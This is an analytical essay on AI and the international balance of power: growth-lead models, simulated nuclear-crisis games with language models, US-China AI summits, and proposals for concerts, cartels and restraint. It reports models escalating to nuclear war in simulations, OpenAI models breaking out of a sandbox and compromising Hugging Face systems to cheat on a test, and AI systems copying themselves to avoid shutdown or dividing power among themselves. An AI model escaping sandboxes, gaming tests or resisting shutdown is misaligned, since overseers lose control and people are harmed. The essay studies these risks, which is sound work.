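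They also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good in some areas and ordinary in others. This description probably fits late 2026 best, because AI has advanced much faster in hacking than in anything that requires laboratories or factories. A rival could face a sudden shift in one kind of conflict while the overall balance of power changed slowly.

### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

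*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that the leader in AI might also come to dominate through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Balancing would be difficult in that case, since in the past states combined much less often against trading sea powers than against land powers.

Sytsma's model shows when an economic lead would fade and when it would grow. It follows a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. With plenty of hardware, the core of the model is:

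- change in x = βz − ax
- change in z = ρx − bz

Here x is the leader's advantage in quality and z is its advantage in use. Both fade at rates a and b as others catch up. But wider use helps developers improve their AI (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). The lead grows if βρ > ab.

In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both 0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ (0.81) exceeds ab (0.04) and the lead grows even though rivals copy quickly. In another, a and b are both 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so βρ (0.005) is less than ab (0.0625) and the lead disappears. The lead can also grow if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware, or if better AI directly speeds up AI research, in which case a becomes negative.

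Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, and each run covered 20 years.

- In about a fifth of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up.
- In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the head start and how fast investment responded, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income.
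- In the rest, the lead was growing more slowly. After 20 years, the leader's income was about 30 percent higher on average.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how often the follower caught up.

These shares are not probabilities. AI research sped itself up in 96 percent of the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, but the chosen range made this likely from the start. The rate at which a lead in quality grows or shrinks by itself was drawn from between −0.30 and 0.50 a year, so it was positive in about five eighths of the draws. The model also assumes that AI can completely replace human labor, and it leaves out alliances and other political responses.

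Sytsma then tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader had five times its income. The first restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and hardware growth, and the second limited how widely other countries used the leader's AI. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that the strongest version of each policy prevented.

| Policy | When AI speeds up its own development | When it does not |
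|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips, supply chains and hardware | 12% | 93% |
| Limit use in other countries | 1% | 19% |

Strong restrictions that began early enough prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps in runs where AI sped up its own development. Even in those runs, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold advantage. Rivals would have time to notice, but based on Sytsma's results, they would have to act long before the gap became extreme. That may be politically difficult, because a government would have to accept the downsides of confronting a rival whose lead was still modest.

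### Turning AI into power

A lead in AI gives a country more power only if it can put the AI to use. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that neither the United States nor China would dominate automatically by building AGI first. The AI would have to do particular valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

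- faster economic growth
- more influence over what people read and hear
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control over AI
- political effects at home and abroad

The fourth could weaken the country that got there first. Political upheaval over lost jobs might do the same.

Armed forces can be slow to adopt new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. Software that finds weaknesses in a network can be useful the day it arrives, but a better aircraft still needs a factory, pilots and bases. The longer it takes to turn AI into military power, the more time rivals have to copy the AI or defend against it.

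China's policy is also partly a bet on converting AI into power by using it widely. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry, health care and government rather than to build AGI. CNAS, however, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, though it matters less there than in Silicon Valley. If China puts slightly weaker AI to work faster, a seven-month lag in models may be a poor guide to which country is gaining power.

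Slow conversion won't reassure a government that expects the worst. CNAS itself recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and that it be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft would be a form of balancing, probably faster than building new weapons, whereas stopping China by force would be preventive war.

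### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In a crisis, a government may have only hours to respond, as in July 1914, and it may ask AI for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

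GPT-5.2 won more often and escalated further when games had a deadline. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models but six of the eight with a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where the use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear attack just before the deadline.

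Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war once. Two more all-out nuclear wars happened when the simulation's random accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme moves.

In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted. This argument looks like Powell's logic, but the instructions had encouraged it. Claude wrote in one game that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again." Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2. Payne ran few games, and all three models are now old.

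Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, using single questions instead of long games. They gave eight models 9,514 prompts, based on 151 scenarios by international relations experts, and asked each prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and most of those choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

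The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines this effect.

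Neither experiment shows what a government would do, since people would still make the decision. But officials with only ten minutes to decide may ask a model just once, without the time to repeat the question and notice that the answers differ.

### When the precedents stop applying

Whether balancing can keep pace depends on whether rivals can respond before a lead becomes decisive. The boundaries below are rough, but they follow from the response times above.

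| Time before a lead becomes decisive | What rivals could still do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | Build submarines and chip factories, form alliances, negotiate treaties | The nuclear rivalry after 1949 |
| Two to five years | Copy the AI, build data centers, bring existing forces together | The American atomic monopoly |
| Six months to a year | Copy the AI if the usual lag holds; use existing forces and computers | The coalition of 1813, at best |
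| Weeks or less | Use forces and plans that already exist | July 1914, for the time pressure |

The European balance of power is a useful precedent mainly for the first two rows. Its members took years to learn that they had to fight together, and they survived long enough to do so. On timescales shorter than about a year, a rival has to match the leader's AI almost as soon as it appears, and the lag of 4 to 14 months between American and Chinese models leaves little or no margin. On a timescale of weeks, even a conference like those the Concert of Europe called would be too slow, since the London conference took more than two months to agree on terms for Belgium's separation.

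Nuclear deterrence depends less on speed because the retaliatory force already exists, but if a rival learns to find a state's submarines, replacing them can take more than a decade.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that one AI developer's lead over another lasts months, while turning a lead into military or economic dominance would probably take years. That leaves some room for balancing. But a government that believed the AI Futures Project's forecast might think it had little, and in Powell's model a declining state attacks because it expects to be weaker later.

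## 2023 to 2026: attempts at agreement on AI, and who the parties would be

A government that fears a sudden shift in power can try to agree on limits with its rivals beforehand. Governments have discussed AI at a series of summits since 2023, but so far they have found it much harder to agree on limits than to agree to meet.

### The talks so far

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm." In Seoul the following May, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks acceptable. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain refused. A fourth summit followed in New Delhi a year later.

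The two leading AI powers also talked directly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited President Trump in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the word AI, while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue," according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

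The Washington summit produced no limits on AI itself. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that Trump meant to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is." The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, and in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

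Britain wants something broader. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact," which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt while Britain chairs it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
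- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first of these. The day before Burnham spoke, the AI Security Institute wrote to him that there are "no known methods" for making a model act consistently as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

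Chinese officials have warned about loss of control for several years. In July 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse," and in 2024 a government standards committee warned that AI might one day copy itself and try to take control from people. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) mentions two later warnings. China's internet regulator was worried about advanced models escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them, a fear that Americans could share. The state security minister wrote that American AI threatened Chinese infrastructure, which is a reason for China to race.

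### How close this comes to a concert

| Condition | Europe after 1815 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent shared disaster | More than twenty years of war | None |
| Shared fear | A new French bid for dominance, and revolution | Loss of control, though leaders disagree about the danger |
| Gains to distribute | Land from Napoleon's empire | Chips and access to the best models |
| Regular meetings | 26 in a century | Four AI summits since 2023, and frequent talks between Trump and Xi |
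| Few members | Four, then five | Two leading states and a handful of companies |

Regular meetings between leaders are the closest match to the Concert of Europe. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of 2026, and they had planned a fourth in the United States. The rulers of the Concert powers met far less often.

The lack of a disaster may matter less than it seems, because a bad scare can sometimes be enough to bring rivals to an agreement. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which almost nobody died. AI has produced some smaller scares. Gunitsky recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. In November someone attacked the computers of Britain's work and pensions ministry, apparently with the help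 of AI. But neither incident has persuaded Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

Dividing the gains is a bigger problem. In 1815 each power received roughly what it could have won by force, and the amount of land to divide was fixed. The United States could offer China chips in return for limits that both sides can check, but it has been moving in the opposite direction. Even a fair division of computing power might not stay fair for long, because better algorithms keep changing what a given number of chips can do.

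An agreement is easier to negotiate among few members, but two may be too few to enforce it. When France hesitated to leave Belgium in 1831, several other powers could press it to go. If China or the United States broke an agreement on AI, there would be no third country with comparable AI to help the other restrain it.

### A standing concert

Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan proposed a new concert in a 2021 Project Syndicate article. Its members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together had about 70 percent of the world's economic output and military spending. They would keep senior representatives at a permanent headquarters. Four regional organizations, including the African Union, would also have delegations there and take part in discussions about their regions.

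The group would discuss crises and new rules but leave decisions to the United Nations and other bodies. Members would respect existing borders and would not overthrow one another's governments. Members could still act alone when they thought their vital interests were at stake. Haass and Kupchan admit that this would mean accepting illiberal governments as legitimate and giving smaller countries less of a say.

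They criticized G7 and G20 summits as occasional events that spend too much time haggling over communiqués. The Manchester Compact could have the same problem, and a permanent headquarters would suit a technology that changes every month. But the proposal was not designed for AI. Its members would include Russia, despite its weak AI industry, but not Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. The exception for vital interests is also a serious weakness for AI, because a government that thought its rival was about to build superintelligence would invoke it.

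### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe think AI is nearly impossible to inspect without exposing other secrets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose an "AI cartel" instead of a universal treaty. The cartel would give leading companies a formal role alongside leading states, and its members would make military AI recognizable, for example with watermarks that others can verify.

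Companies would join for commercial reasons. Governments would pay more for products that met the standards, keep other suppliers out of valuable markets and help with the cost of complying. If the standards cost a company $1 billion a year, it would join if membership brought it $3 billion in extra profit, but not if it sold mostly outside the cartel and would gain only $500 million.

Ordinary cartels break down when members secretly sell more than they agreed to. A member of this cartel could similarly be tempted to let its army use a model labeled civilian. Outsiders are also a problem, since anyone can download a good open model and adapt it. The cartel would make it easier to tell military AI from civilian AI, but that wouldn't help if a civilian system escaped.

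A cartel might also do more to protect its members from competition than to protect anyone from AI. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing AI. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes the company's warning seriously but says it should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China.

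### How a leading state could show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what the United States could do without a treaty. It defines restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries even if AI gave the United States the power to do so. Restraint is meant to make a preventive attack less likely, but it faces a commitment problem, because any American government would want to look restrained until it was strong enough that it no longer needed to.

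An example with invented numbers shows which kinds of promise might work. Suppose an aggressive American government values dominating its rivals at 120 and a peaceful lead at 50. If it spends 20 on a gesture of goodwill, it still gets 100 by waiting and then dominating, so its rivals can't tell from the gesture whether it is peaceful. If it instead places assets worth 80 in escrow, which it forfeits if it attacks its rivals' sovereignty, domination is worth 40, and even an aggressive government prefers the peaceful lead.

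But if AI then doubles the value of both domination and the peaceful lead, domination is worth 160 after the loss of the escrow and the peaceful lead is worth 100. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Somebody would also have to keep the escrowed assets from a country strong enough to dominate everyone. Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem, in which governments change. A rival might believe one president and still fear the next, or fear how power would change the current one.

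The most ambitious option is to make domination impossible. The United States could build AI that lacks the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that refuses to help violate their sovereignty. Rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret AI without these limits, and that each model would build the limits into its successors. Patell and Guest point out that nobody can yet make models refuse reliably. Limits that nobody could remove would also conflict with being able to correct AI that goes wrong, which Burnham and Xi both say they want.

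Their case is stronger when rivals are uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The overall chance that China loses its independence this way is 10 percent. If American promises halve the last figure, the overall chance falls to 5 percent, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. If China were sure that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the same promises would still leave the danger at 20 percent. Restraint therefore has more chance of working before a breakthrough than after one.

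### Companies that hold the capability

Before Burnham announced his compact, he called Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, to ask what they were seeing in their own research. No government in 1815 had to rely on a private firm to learn how strong its army was about to become. Dependence on companies also weakens an incident channel between Washington and Beijing, because a company will usually know about an incident before its government does.

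Patell and Guest think this difference matters less than it seems. Governments can buy what companies build, as the United States did with contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also treat a company as part of the state whatever its legal status. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the wins as evidence of American power.

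Control of these companies is still in dispute, however. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. *Will there be an AI hegemon?*, a post on LessWrong, treats the quarrel as a test of whether states can still restrain AI companies, and argues that Anthropic has been able to prevail because its technology is indispensable. The legal outcome is less clear, because a California court and the appeals court in Washington responded differently to the Pentagon's decision. For now the government can punish a company that refuses its terms, but it cannot easily replace what the company makes. A foreign power negotiating with Washington would have to wonder whether Washington could make American AI companies comply with an agreement.

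### AI systems that nobody controls

Every order from 1648 onward rested on the assumption that governments could control their own weapons, which may not hold for AI. Gunitsky argues that deterrence requires something to hold hostage, and that an AI system acting against its owners has no territory, people or cities to lose. Its owners could threaten to switch it off, but that works only if the system expects the punishment and cares about surviving. A system that can copy itself to another server may have little to fear.

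A balance among states does not restrain such a system, and it may create more chances for one to appear. If five projects each have an independent 2 percent chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent a year. But several AI powers would have more ways to detect and fight an escaped system than a single power whose only advanced AI had turned against it.

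Gunitsky thinks the relationship between governments and their armies is a better model for AI than nuclear deterrence. A ruler needs an army strong enough to defend the country, but such an army could also overthrow the ruler. Autocrats who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones, split up commands and limit contact between units, which makes their armies worse at fighting foreign enemies. Safety measures similarly limit what an AI system can do.

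This comparison explains why rivalry between states could make AI harder to control. A government that feels safe can keep tight restrictions on its AI, while one that fears falling behind will be tempted to relax them. The comparison is less useful as a guide to keeping control, because governments restrain officers partly by the threat of prison, and there is no obvious equivalent for AI systems. Gunitsky raises the same difficulty about deterrence.

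Many AI systems might keep one another in check, as some people hope, but the balance of power protected only those whose strength others needed. If three AI systems held 45, 30 and 22 percent of all power and people held 3, no coalition would need the people, and the systems could divide what people had, as Poland's neighbors divided Poland. People are in a much stronger position today because they run the power stations and chip factories, but that protection would weaken as machines took over the work.

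### Whether a common danger could hold rivals together

A danger to every state might also give states a reason to cooperate. Gunitsky describes the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who died in 2023. Sears argued that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI have made each state's survival depend on what other states do, and that treating such threats as national security matters can make them worse. In *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones builds on Sears's ideas and recommends a "common security" arrangement among the great powers.

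Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* points out that hostile states have worked together on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. The ozone case is encouraging, but it was easy because companies found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the layer, and no country expected those chemicals to help it dominate the others.

Fear of revolution after 1815 is a closer parallel. Like an AI system loose on the internet, a revolution could spread across borders without any government sending it. This fear helped keep Austria, Prussia and Russia together for decades. It was also why Russia helped Austria put down the Hungarian revolution in 1849 and asked for no land in return. Governments might likewise cooperate to shut down an escaped AI system, even while they competed over other things.

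Still, the powers never agreed on how dangerous revolution was. Britain thought the eastern monarchies exaggerated the danger, much as Trump thinks warnings about AI are exaggerated. AI rivals, unlike those powers, are also competing to build what they fear. And the common fear did not outweigh other interests for long. Five years after Russian troops saved its empire, Austria threatened Russia with war over the Danube provinces.
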